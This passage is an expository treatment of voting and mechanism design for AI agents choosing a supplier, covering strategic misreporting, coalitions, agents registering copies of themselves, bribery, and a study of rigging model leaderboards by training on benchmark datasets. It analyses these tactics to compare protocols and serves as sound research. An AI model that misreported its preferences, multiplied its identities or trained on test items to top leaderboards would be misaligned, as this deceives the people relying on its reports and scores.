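Heitzig and colleagues avoid this with *MaxParC* ("maximal partial consensus"), which lets agents make their approval conditional. A rating of 33 means "I approve this option if fewer than 33% of the agents don't". If all three agents give the compromise this rating, it wins. If one of them withdraws, a third of the agents no longer approve, so the other two approvals lapse. The agents then face an equal lottery over their three favourites, worth only 3.33 to each. Honest cooperation can therefore be stable, but MaxParC isn't strategyproof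 either. An agent that expects the others to approve the compromise unconditionally still does better by withholding its own approval.

The *Nash Lottery* maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected ratings. In the example with two agents, the rule selects B if both rate honestly. If the second agent rates B at 4 instead of 9, the rule gives B a probability of 5/6 and C a probability of 1/6, which raises that agent's true expected value from 9 to 9.17.

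In simulations of almost three million decisions, Heitzig and colleagues found that both methods produced about as much total welfare as common voting rules. They recommend such methods for groups that make frequent decisions of modest importance. But people may not agree to use them. In an experiment in which groups allocated money, a sizeable fraction of participants preferred a lottery-based method to plurality, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

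### Rules that return a set of tied winners

A rule can also return several winners and leave the final choice to somebody else. If the company breaks the tie with a known lottery, Gibbard's theorem applies. But agents may not know how the company will break the tie, or they may disagree about it. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, mention the American presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives had to settle and whose result some voters expected more than others did.

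Their theorem, which Endriss presents in terms of optimists and pessimists, allows agents to hold almost any beliefs about how ties are broken. An agent can manipulate if, whatever positive probabilities it gives to the options in each set, some values consistent with its ranking make it prefer the set it gets by lying. This happens exactly when an optimist or a pessimist would prefer the new set, because an agent may like the best option, or dislike the worst, strongly enough to outweigh the rest.

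Duggan and Schwartz prove that with three or more options, some agent can manipulate any rule that meets three conditions. Every option must be among the winners for some combination of rankings. No agent's top-ranked option may always be the sole winner. There must be a single winner when all the agents submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and that agent only swaps the top two options.

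The theorem fails without the last condition. A rule that always returns all the suppliers meets the other two conditions, and nobody can manipulate it. The same is true of a rule that returns the first choices of Cost and Security. Endriss's version, described earlier, doesn't restrict ties in this way because its other conditions are stricter.

A weaker standard of strategyproofness allows better rules. Suppose the company chooses the supplier that beats each of the others in a majority vote, and returns all three if none does. If Cost ranks A, B, C, Security ranks B, C, A and Speed ranks C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle and all three suppliers tie. Cost can make B the sole winner by reporting B, A, C.

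Duggan and Schwartz count this as manipulation, because Cost might strongly dislike C. But Cost would regret the lie if the tie was almost certain to go to A. If we count a lie as manipulation only when there are fixed values for which it benefits the agent under every belief about the tie, nobody can manipulate this rule with three agents and three suppliers. For groups of this size, the rule is the same as the *top cycle*, which returns the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. Lederer shows that a mild form of strategyproofness helps to single out the top cycle in general. When agents may be indifferent between options, however, Lederer shows that even very weak forms rule out attractive set-valued rules.

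Gibbard argued that asking whether agents can manipulate a rule with ties makes no sense without considering how the ties are broken. Duggan and Schwartz reply that the tie-break is often unpredictable or of little interest in itself. For the company, though, the tie-break decides who gets the contract. If the company breaks the three-way tie with an equal lottery, Cost gets 5.33 on average by being honest and 6 by telling the lie that makes B win.

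## Accepting a protocol that can be manipulated

A company that can't restrict its agents' preferences, charge them or leave the choice to a lottery can still use an ordinary rule such as plurality and accept that agents will sometimes misreport. The company wants honest reports only because they help it find a good supplier, and misreporting doesn't always lead to a worse one. So it needs to know which results to expect when its agents act strategically.

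### What happens when everyone strategises

If we treat the values in the supplier example as comparable, Speed's vote for B under plurality helps the group, because it changes the winner from A, with a total value of 15, to B, with a total of 18. Cost's misreport under Borda lowers the total.

Other agents may respond to a misreport, so we should look for Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own vote. Three agents can cast 27 combinations of votes under plurality, and five of these are equilibria.

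| Cost votes for | Security votes for | Speed votes for | Winner | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B | 18 |
| B | B | B | B | 18 |
| A | A | C | A | 15 |
| A | A | A | A | 15 |
| C | C | C | C | 9 |

In the last row, C wins although Cost and Security both rank it last. Either agent would be outvoted if it alone changed its vote, so neither has a reason to change. If the company repeated the vote and each agent responded only to the previous round, C could keep winning indefinitely.

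We can rule out this equilibrium if agents never cast a dominated vote, meaning one for which another vote is sometimes better for them and never worse. Because ties go to A, Cost can never do better than voting for A. Security can never do better than voting for B, since A wins anyway if the other two vote for A and C. If Speed works this out, it votes for B, and only the first row of the table remains.

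This prediction depends on the tie-break. If ties went to C instead, Speed would always vote for C, and Cost and Security would have to agree on A or B to keep C from winning. The table gives the winner, then its value to Cost and to Security.

| | Security votes for A | Security votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost votes for A | A (10, 5) | C (0, 0) |
| Cost votes for B | C (0, 0) | B (6, 8) |

Cost and Security each do better if the other gives way. In another equilibrium, both choose at random, with Cost naming A with probability 8/13 and Security naming A with probability 3/8. They then fail to agree 53% of the time, in which case C wins.

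Under Borda, too, Speed can counter Cost's misreport. If Cost reports A, C, B, so that A is winning, Speed can report B, C, A. B then wins with four points to A's three, and no agent can gain by changing its report again. Cost's lie therefore does lasting harm only if Speed doesn't respond.

### Honesty as the best reply to an agent's beliefs

Speed gains by voting for B because it knows how the others will vote. Instead of strategyproofness, a designer could require only that honesty be best for each agent on average, given what it believes about the others and assuming that they are honest. Economists call this *Bayesian incentive compatibility*.

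Suppose Speed thinks that each of the other agents is equally likely to vote for A, B or C, independently of the other.

| Speed votes for | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected value to Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (honest) | 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 5.44 |
| B | 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3.22 |
| A | 7/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1.44 |

Speed does best by voting honestly, and so would an agent with any other ranking and any values that fit it. Majumdar and Sen (2004) show in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* that many rules have this property when agents consider all rankings equally likely. According to Mishra's *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms* (2014), it is enough that a rule treats the options alike and that an option never stops winning because an agent moves it up one place.

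The guarantee is fragile, since Speed's votes for B and C give A the same chance of winning only because B and C are equally popular. If B were slightly more popular than C, voting for B would make A less likely to win, so an agent with Speed's ranking that cared almost only about avoiding A would lie and vote for B. If C were slightly more popular, an agent that ranked B, C, A could have the same reason to vote for C.

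Suppose there are at least three options, agents may have any ranking, and an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Majumdar and Sen prove that, for almost all beliefs in which the agents' rankings are independent, only a dictatorship makes honesty best for agents whatever values they place on the options. The exceptions, such as beliefs that make every ranking equally likely, require different events to have exactly equal probabilities.

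This theorem is less damaging if the designer knows roughly how strongly the agents feel. If Speed thought each of the other agents was as likely to vote for A as for B, then with its actual values of 9, 4 and 0 it would keep voting for C as long as it gave each of them more than a 1/8 chance of voting for C. But the designer does need to know what agents believe. A handful of capable AI agents that know one another's roles and past votes are unlikely to think every ranking equally likely, or to keep the same beliefs from one decision to the next.

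Agents may also see their own preferences as evidence about the others'. *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (Halpern, Li and Procaccia, 2023) shows that honesty is best under plurality if each agent thinks its favourite is at least as likely as any given rival to have the larger vote total among the other voters, and would still think so if it learned the two totals but not which was which. Under Borda, whatever the number of voters, honesty isn't best for some beliefs of this kind.

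Such beliefs are reasonable for agents that are all trying to identify the best answer to the same question. They make less sense for Speed, which knows that Cost and Security have different objectives. *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Majumdar and Sen, 2021) also limits this approach by showing that an efficient rule must be a dictatorship if it makes honesty best under every belief in the paper's class of positively correlated beliefs.

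A rule may be bad even when honesty is best given the agents' beliefs. Mishra describes a rule for three agents and two options that picks the option with fewer votes unless the vote is unanimous. An honest agent gets its favourite exactly when the other two agree. If each agent has an 80% chance of preferring A, the other two agree 68% of the time, so honesty is best. But an agent that knew the others disagreed would lie.

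### Making every equilibrium acceptable

Suppose instead that the agents know one another's preferences but the company doesn't. The company could ask each agent to report everyone's preferences, and ignore a single report that differs from the rest. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium, because no agent could change the result alone. For the same reason, it would also be an equilibrium for all the agents to give the same false report.

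A protocol *Nash-implements* a goal if its equilibria produce exactly the results that the goal allows at each profile. This is possible only if the goal is monotonic, meaning that an acceptable option stays acceptable when it loses no ground in any agent's ranking. To see why, suppose A wins in an equilibrium. Then no agent can get a result it prefers to A by changing only its own action. If preferences change but A loses no ground, this is still true, so the same actions are still an equilibrium and A must still be acceptable.

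*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) proves that monotonicity is enough when there are at least three agents and the goal accepts any option that all of them, or all but one, rank first. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) gives a protocol that works for every such goal. Suppose the company will accept any supplier unless all the agents prefer the same alternative to it. Under the protocol, each agent reports a full profile, names a supplier and chooses a number from 1 to 3.

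1. If the agents report the same profile and name the same supplier, and that supplier is acceptable according to the profile, it wins.
2. If one agent dissents from such an agreement, the agreed supplier still wins unless the dissenter names one that it likes less according to the others' report. The dissenter then gets the supplier it named.
3. In all other cases, the company adds up the numbers and divides by 3. The remainder determines which agent's named supplier wins.

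The second step gives agents a reason to break shared lies. Suppose all three agents truly prefer A to B, but they agree to name B and say that Cost ranks it first. Cost can dissent and name A. The others have reported that Cost likes A less than B, so the company grants the request, and Cost gets a supplier it prefers. Monotonicity ensures that some agent can break any shared lie that leads to an unacceptable supplier. If the agents agree on the truth, a dissenter can only get something worse. Under the third step, any agent can get its favourite by changing its number, so no result is stable while the agents' favourites differ.

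The goal in this example is weak, though, because the company would have to accept any of A, B and C, since each is some agent's first choice. If it wants one particular supplier at each profile, the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem applies and leaves only dictatorships under the conditions given earlier. Plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule also fail when they return all tied winners, even if the company only requires every equilibrium to produce one of them.

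The company can achieve many more goals if it accepts a tiny chance of a wrong result. Maskin and Sjöström report that, with three or more agents, a protocol can then come as close as the company likes to any goal that depends only on the agents' preferences over lotteries. More goals are also achievable if agents never use dominated strategies, an assumption that removed the equilibrium at C under plurality. With only two agents, it is impossible to tell which one is dissenting. With two agents and all strict rankings possible, the only Nash-implementable goals that never accept an option when both agents prefer another are dictatorships.

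AI agents may know one another's objectives if they can read one another's instructions, but a company that can also read those instructions doesn't need such a protocol. The protocol is more useful when the agents belong to firms that know each other well and the organiser knows less than they do. Even then, the agents have to settle on the same equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström don't intend these protocols to be realistic, and the numbers in the third step are mainly a device for eliminating unwanted equilibria. The simple version also doesn't allow for agents choosing their actions at random.

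### Disagreements settled in stages

A protocol with several stages can achieve goals that aren't monotonic. Moore and Repullo (1988) show that three stages are enough in many economic settings, even for a goal with a single acceptable result, and sometimes with only two agents. The agents are predicted to play a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each agent's plan is a best reply even at points that the game never reaches.

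Maskin and Sjöström describe a two-stage protocol of this kind that uses payments. Suppose Cost and Security are choosing between A and B. Security values A at 5 and B at 8. Cost values B at 6 and A at either 10 (high) or 7 (low). Both agents know whether Cost's value for A is high or low, but the company doesn't. The company wants the option with the higher total value, which is A if Cost's value for A is high and B if it is low.

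1. Both agents announce "high" or "low". If they agree, the company buys from A after "high" and from B after "low", and nobody pays anything.
2. If they disagree, Cost pays a fine of 20. It then chooses between A for a further charge of 2 and B for no further charge. If its choice supports Security's announcement, Security receives 20. Otherwise Security pays 20.

In the second stage, Cost chooses A only if its value for A is high, because A is then worth 4 more to it than B. If the value is low, the difference is only 1.

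Suppose Cost's value is low and both agents plan to say "high". If Security says "low" instead, Cost will choose B, and Security will get both B and the reward of 20. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is the opposite lie. If both agents tell the truth, neither wants to cause a disagreement, because it would have to pay a fine. In the only equilibrium, the company gets the better supplier and nobody pays, whereas VCG often leaves a surplus of payments.

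The protocol assumes that Security knows Cost's values and trusts Cost to choose sensibly after paying a fine. If Security misjudged Cost's value one time in ten and both reported what they believed, Cost would lose at least 2 on average in fines. A language model might also choose differently after reading in its prompt that it has just lost 20. Maskin and Sjöström warn that agents may renegotiate a bad result, which can defeat protocols that rely on punishment. Programs that can talk outside the protocol could easily renegotiate.

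### Large groups

In a large market, one report may have almost no effect on prices. Azevedo and Budish call a protocol *strategyproof in the large* if an agent that takes prices as given has no reason to lie. The definition requires only that honesty be nearly optimal in a large enough market, for a range of possible beliefs about the other reports.

Suppose two computing slots are for sale. Winners pay the highest losing bid for each slot, or nothing if no bid loses. Cost values each slot at 10, and Security wants one slot and values it at 8. If both bid honestly, Cost buys both slots for 8 each and nets 4. If Cost asks for only one slot, both agents get one for free and Cost nets 10. With thousands of buyers and slots, hiding demand for one slot would hardly change the price, so Cost would have little reason to do it.

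A larger market doesn't make truthful bidding optimal if buyers pay their own bids. An agent that values a slot at 9 and expects to win with a bid just above 5 should bid just above 5, however many other buyers there are. Azevedo and Budish's standard therefore separates protocols in which truthful reporting becomes nearly optimal as the market grows from those in which it doesn't.

In a shared decision, misreporting often matters less in a large group because every vote matters less. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, consider a plurality voter whose favourite can't win because everyone else is equally likely to vote for either of two rivals. The voter's gain from voting for the rival it prefers falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

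Leung and colleagues reduce this incentive by eliminating only options that trail the leader by more than about √n votes (about 100 votes with 10,000 voters), then recounting and repeating. An agent that uses round probabilities and treats the others' rankings as independent draws from the same distribution then expects to have almost no influence on which options survive. Leung and colleagues also add a tiny chance of using another rule that strictly rewards honesty, which makes honesty exactly optimal for such agents as long as the differences between their values aren't too small.

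These results offer little reassurance in the case of Cost, Security and Speed. Each of the three agents can easily change the outcome, and capable programs may distinguish between probabilities that people would round to the same number.

### Is manipulation wrong?

One common objection to manipulation is that it is dishonest. Dowding and van Hees (*In Praise of Manipulation*, 2006) reply that an agent can manipulate sincerely, by voting for an option because it wants that option to win. Speed does this when it votes for B under plurality. They compare such votes to buying beer when you can't afford champagne, which doesn't involve pretending to prefer beer.

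By the same standard, Cost's misreport under Borda is insincere, because Cost moves C above B to help A. Dowding and van Hees prove that plurality never requires this kind of lie. Any agent or group that can gain by manipulating a plurality vote can do so by voting for the option they want to win.

This defence is persuasive if everybody understands a vote as a choice of what to support. It is weaker if agents are asked to state their true preferences, since Speed would answer falsely by naming B as its favourite.

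Dowding and van Hees also answer objections from Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis, including that manipulation rewards skill. They blame this on unequal information and argue that the chance to gain encourages voters to learn how the system works and what others want. The Borda example partly supports them, since Cost's lie succeeds only if Speed doesn't respond. But equal skill isn't always enough, because Cost and Security can end up with C if they both misreport under Borda. The skill of AI agents may also depend on which models their owners can afford, and an owner can't make up for a weaker model by learning more about the voting rule.

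A second objection is that manipulation wastes effort. Dowding and van Hees regard learning about others' views, compromising and forming coalitions as valuable parts of democracy. A company has less reason to value these activities for their own sake when programs do them. It may still benefit if Speed learns that C can't win and supports B, but it could also encourage that by letting the agents talk before they vote.

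Strategic votes can also convey how strongly an agent feels, which the philosopher Aki Lehtinen considers an advantage. Suppose Speed again thinks the other agents are equally likely to vote for A or B. We saw that it gives up on C when it thinks each of them has less than a 1/8 chance of voting for C. If B were worth only 1 to Speed instead of 4, it would give up on C only when that chance was below about 3%. Whether Speed compromises therefore depends partly on how much it likes B, which an honest plurality vote would never show.

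Manipulation can also hide what agents prefer. Dowding and van Hees argue that citizens mainly need to know how their representatives vote, not what they privately prefer. They also say that people can mislead one another even in a contest between two candidates, for example by making one side's victory look so certain that its supporters stay at home. But a company that draws up its next shortlist from old ballots, as in the earlier example, needs to know the agents' preferences.

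They regard unpredictability as the strongest of Satterthwaite's objections, and accept that manipulation may be very harmful in some cases. The plurality vote with ties going to C is one such case, because Cost and Security may fail to coordinate even if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences.

In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) concludes that anyone who uses a measure of manipulability to recommend a voting rule should say what harm manipulation does and show that the measure tracks it. If a company worries about ending up with bad suppliers, it should compare the results its agents reach when they all act strategically. If it needs accurate records, it should count how often its agents misreport, even when the result is good. If it worries about unequal skill, it should test how much a stronger model gains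 against weaker ones. Manipulation leverage, which compares a lie with extra honest votes, measures none of these harms directly.

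## Coalitions, copied agents and outside influence

A strategyproof rule protects against a single agent sending a false report while the other reports and the list of suppliers stay fixed. Software agents can easily violate these conditions by agreeing on their reports beforehand or by registering one program under several names. The suppliers also care who wins, so they may pay an agent or try to change the list.

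### Coalitions

A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group of agents can gain by misreporting together. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) defines a strong and a weak version. The strong version rules out any joint misreport that benefits at least one member and harms none, while the weak version rules out only those that benefit every member. The two versions are the same for a shared decision with strict rankings, because a new winner leaves each member better or worse off. They can differ when agents care only about their own share or make payments.

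The median rule is group strategyproof when all agents have single-peaked rankings. A group can move the median to the right only if at least one member whose favourite is at or to the left of the old median names something to the right of it. That member is then worse off, because it prefers the old median to the new one. The same argument applies to moving the median to the left.

This protection disappears if the company takes separate medians for several terms. In the earlier contract example, the medians were 7 days for delivery and 3 years for contract length. Suppose Cost, whose ideal is 10 days and 5 years, cares mostly about contract length, and Speed, whose ideal is 2 days and 3 years, cares mostly about delivery. If both report 6 days and 4 years, those figures become the medians and both agents are better off, though neither could have gained by misreporting alone. Barberà, Berga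 and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, give conditions on the domain under which every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof.

Deferred acceptance meets only the weak version, and only for the applicants. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no group of applicants can make all its members better off by lying. But as we saw, Speed can get Cost and Security their favourites by ranking C first, without losing anything. Speed gains nothing from this lie, but a small payment from Cost would give it a reason to tell it.

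VCG meets neither version. In the supplier example, Speed pays 1 because A would beat B by 15 to 14 without Speed. If Cost claims that B is worth 7 instead of 6, A and B tie without Speed, and Speed pays nothing. Cost loses nothing by lying, and Speed could share the saving with it.

Sometimes every member of a coalition gains without any side payment. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, describe two bidders for two goods. Each values its preferred good at 10, the other good at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets its preferred good and pays 8. If both pretend to want only their preferred good, they get the same goods for free, and each one's net gain rises from 2 to 10.

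### One agent under several names

Suppose Speed registers two extra copies of itself. The reports are now A, B, C, C and C, so the median moves from B to C, Speed's favourite.

An agent can also manipulate VCG by posing as several agents. Suppose Speed poses as two agents that each claim a value of 20 for C and nothing for A or B.

| Reports counted | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
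| Cost and Security | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Cost, Security and one Speed identity | 15 | 14 | 20 |
| Cost, Security and both Speed identities | 15 | 14 | 40 |

C wins, and neither of Speed's identities pays anything, because C would have won with only one of them. Speed gets a supplier worth 9 to it for free, whereas it would have ended up with 3 if it had reported honestly. When it exaggerated under one name, it had to pay 15. The total value to the three real agents falls from 18 to 9.

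Yokoo and colleagues call a protocol *false-name-proof* if an agent's dominant strategy is to report truthfully under a single name. They show that this property neither implies nor follows from group strategyproofness. The median rule resists coalitions but not copies, because a coalition can only change existing reports, while copies add new ones. Conversely, VCG resists copies in the auction where both bidders could gain by colluding.

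VCG is safe from copies when the goods are substitutes, but not when bidders need them together. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder values a pair of items at 100, another values it at 80, and neither wants a single item. If both bid truthfully, the second bidder loses. If it instead uses two names and bids 80 for a different item under each, it wins both items and pays 20 for each.

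Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for several goods can always allocate them efficiently. But *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) shows that, even with false-name bidding, VCG secures at least a constant fraction of the best total value if the goods add only a limited amount to one another's value.

### What voting can do when names are free

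In a vote between A and B, a rule that may use chance and treats both options alike must give each a 1/2 probability of winning if each gets one vote. The agent that voted for A could add more votes for A, and to prevent this from helping, the rule must not let extra votes raise A's chances. A therefore has at most a 50% chance of winning even if it leads by 100 votes to 1. The most responsive rule that meets this condition picks an option if everybody votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin.

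With more than two options, the result is worse. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) considers rules that treat all options alike, are false-name-proof and never make an agent regret voting. With some fixed probability k, every such rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that all agents prefer, or flips a fair coin between them if the agents disagree.

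1. With probability k, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all the agents prefer the same one, that option wins. If they disagree, a coin toss decides.

In the supplier example, the agents disagree about every pair, so each supplier wins with probability 1/3 and the reports have no effect. Even if all three agents agreed on a ranking, their second choice could win, as under the earlier random-pair rule.

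No deterministic rule can meet these conditions if agents may rank the options in any order, according to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025).

Better rules exist if the company is willing to favour one option. "Buy from A unless everyone prefers B" is false-name-proof, because a single vote for A is enough to choose A, so extra votes for either option change nothing. Conitzer and Yokoo thought restricting preferences was unlikely to give a good result, since the difficulty already arises with two options. A year later, however, *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) extended this kind of default to options on a line.

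The company fixes a target, say B. If the agents' favourites lie on both sides of B, or any agent names B, then B wins. Otherwise, the favourite closest to B wins. Speed's copies can't change the result in the supplier example, because Security still names B. All of Moulin's fixed votes are at the target, and their number grows with the number of reports. Todo and colleagues prove that on a line, these target rules are the only anonymous, Pareto-optimal and false-name-proof rules that don't use chance.

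De and colleagues reach almost the same rules by studying coalitions. They allow some agents to be indifferent among all the options. Such an agent loses nothing by voting as another agent asks, so it can act as that agent's copy. If two indifferent agents joined the supplier decision, Speed could ask both to name C, and the median would move just as it did with Speed's own copies. De and colleagues show that, with three or more agents, only target rules (plus a default for when everyone is indifferent) make it possible for every option to win and prevent any pair from gaining this way.

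The drawback is a strong bias towards the target. If 99 agents name C and one names B, B wins. This may be acceptable when B is the current supplier and the company wants to change only by broad agreement, but it is a poor way to choose between new candidates.

### Making copies unprofitable

The obvious remedy is to verify identities. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* shows that the company doesn't have to check everybody. Conitzer and Yokoo explain how this works for a majority vote. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, the company asks 41 of A's voters to identify themselves. If they are 41 different agents, A wins. Otherwise, the company removes the voters that failed to respond and starts again.

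The company must check at least two reports from any set that one agent could have profited by submitting. Under VCG, it would ask both of Speed's identities, and Speed could answer for only one. The remaining claim would still win the contract for C, but Speed would again have to pay more than C is worth to it.

A company can also tie voting weight to the agents' principals. If Speed's owner has one vote to divide among three copies, the weighted median is still B. Under VCG, the company can add up the reports from one owner and charge that owner as a single agent. Both methods require reliable records of who owns each agent and company, since an owner might set up several companies instead of several programs. Two agents that run on the same model but serve different owners should count separately.

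Berker and colleagues mention blockchains that weight votes by how much currency each participant has staked. Splitting a stake among several accounts adds no voting weight, but richer participants get more influence. Their measure of manipulation uses extra honest votes only as a unit of comparison, whereas with copied agents the extra votes are themselves the manipulation.

Charging for each extra identity works well in theory for votes between two options. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) let c be the cost of an extra vote, as a share of what winning is worth to an agent. Under their best rule, the leading option wins with probability 1/2 plus c for each vote of its lead, up to 1, and an option that gets all the votes wins for certain. An extra vote then never gains an agent more than it costs. In large groups the lead is usually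 big enough to make the win certain, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

However, the cost of an extra identity has to be large compared with the stakes. If winning is worth 100,000 to an agent and an extra identity costs 1, an option needs a lead of 50,000 votes to be sure of winning. Puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers can make extra identities harder to create on ordinary websites, but they don't help when the legitimate voters are programs.

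Coalitions weaken this remedy too. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters each cast an extra vote, A's probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each supporter gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that prevents such deals, but it responds much less to the votes. When c is 0.1 and each agent prefers A with a probability between one-third and two-thirds, this rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large groups.

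### Bribery and control of the options

In *bribery*, an outsider pays agents to change their reports so that its preferred option wins. Under the median rule, supplier C can win the contract by paying Security to name C. If the values in the example are amounts of money, the bribe must exceed 8, the amount Security loses when C replaces B.

Bribery can still work under a strategyproof rule, but if rankings are strict, an agent whose lie changes the winner always gets a winner it likes less, so the bribe must at least cover that loss. Under Borda, supplier A can win without paying anything, just by telling the Cost agent which lie to use.

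Outsiders can also influence the result by adding or removing options, which is a form of *control*. When everyone votes honestly under plurality, A wins the three-way tie. If an outsider removes C, Speed votes for B instead, and B wins two votes to one.

Adding an option that nobody wants can have the same effect. When all agents report their rankings honestly, B beats A under Borda by 4 points to 3. Suppose supplier A also submits D, a slightly worse version of its own offer, which every agent ranks just below A. With four options, each agent gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from its first choice to its last.

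| Supplier | Cost | Security | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A now wins the tie, although every agent is honest and none has changed its ranking of A and B. The median rule would still pick B, because no agent ranks D first. But even under that rule, whoever draws up the list could make A win by removing B, because Security would then name A.

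### Rigging a model leaderboard

Leaderboards for AI models combine results from many test datasets into one ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats them as elections in which the models are candidates and each dataset's ranking of them is a vote. A developer can raise a model's place in a dataset's ranking by training it on that dataset's questions, so the votes can be manipulated even though datasets have no interests and can't lie. This corresponds to *shift bribery*, in which the briber can only move its preferred option up in a voter's ranking.

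The researchers calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring each model to the top. They compared four rules:

- the average score;
- the median score;
- pairwise majority, under which the winner must at least match every other model on at least half of the datasets;
- mean win rate, which averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset.

They used a test with 57 subjects (MMLU) taken by 22 models, and one with 24 reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) taken by 4,507 models.

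| Rule | Subjects a typical model needs, of 57 | Tasks a typical model needs, of 24 | Models that can top MMLU with five subjects or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 | 3 of 22 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 2 of 22 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 1 of 22 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 1 of 22 |

The average is the easiest method to rig on MMLU, while the median and pairwise majority are slightly easier to rig than the average on BIG-Bench Hard. Mean win rate is the hardest on both. On a typical dataset, a model in the middle of the field beats about half of the others, and the leader beats nearly all of them. Coming first on one more dataset adds only about 0.5 to the sum of the middle model's win rates, so it has to come first on almost every dataset to catch up with the leader.

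However, rigging is more likely to involve a model already near the top than a typical one. Gordienko and colleagues note that it matters most among these top models, and there the advantage of mean win rate is less clear. Every count in the last column includes the existing leader, which needs no extra training. With five tasks or fewer, about 15 models could top BIG-Bench Hard under pairwise majority, compared with about 22 under mean win rate.

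Finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, but the researchers solved these cases exactly with standard software. Their calculations favour the cheat by assuming that training on a dataset gives a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on the others.

Mean win rate is also open to control. Without ties, it ranks models in the same order as Borda, so a developer could improve its model's position by submitting a slightly weaker version, as supplier A did with D. Many BIG-Bench Hard entries are close variants from the same source. HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, switched one of its leaderboards from mean win rate to average scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are included. The switch removed this weakness, but averaging was the easiest rule to rig on MMLU. Under pairwise majority, other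 entries can't affect the comparison between two models, but the majorities may form a cycle and leave no winner.
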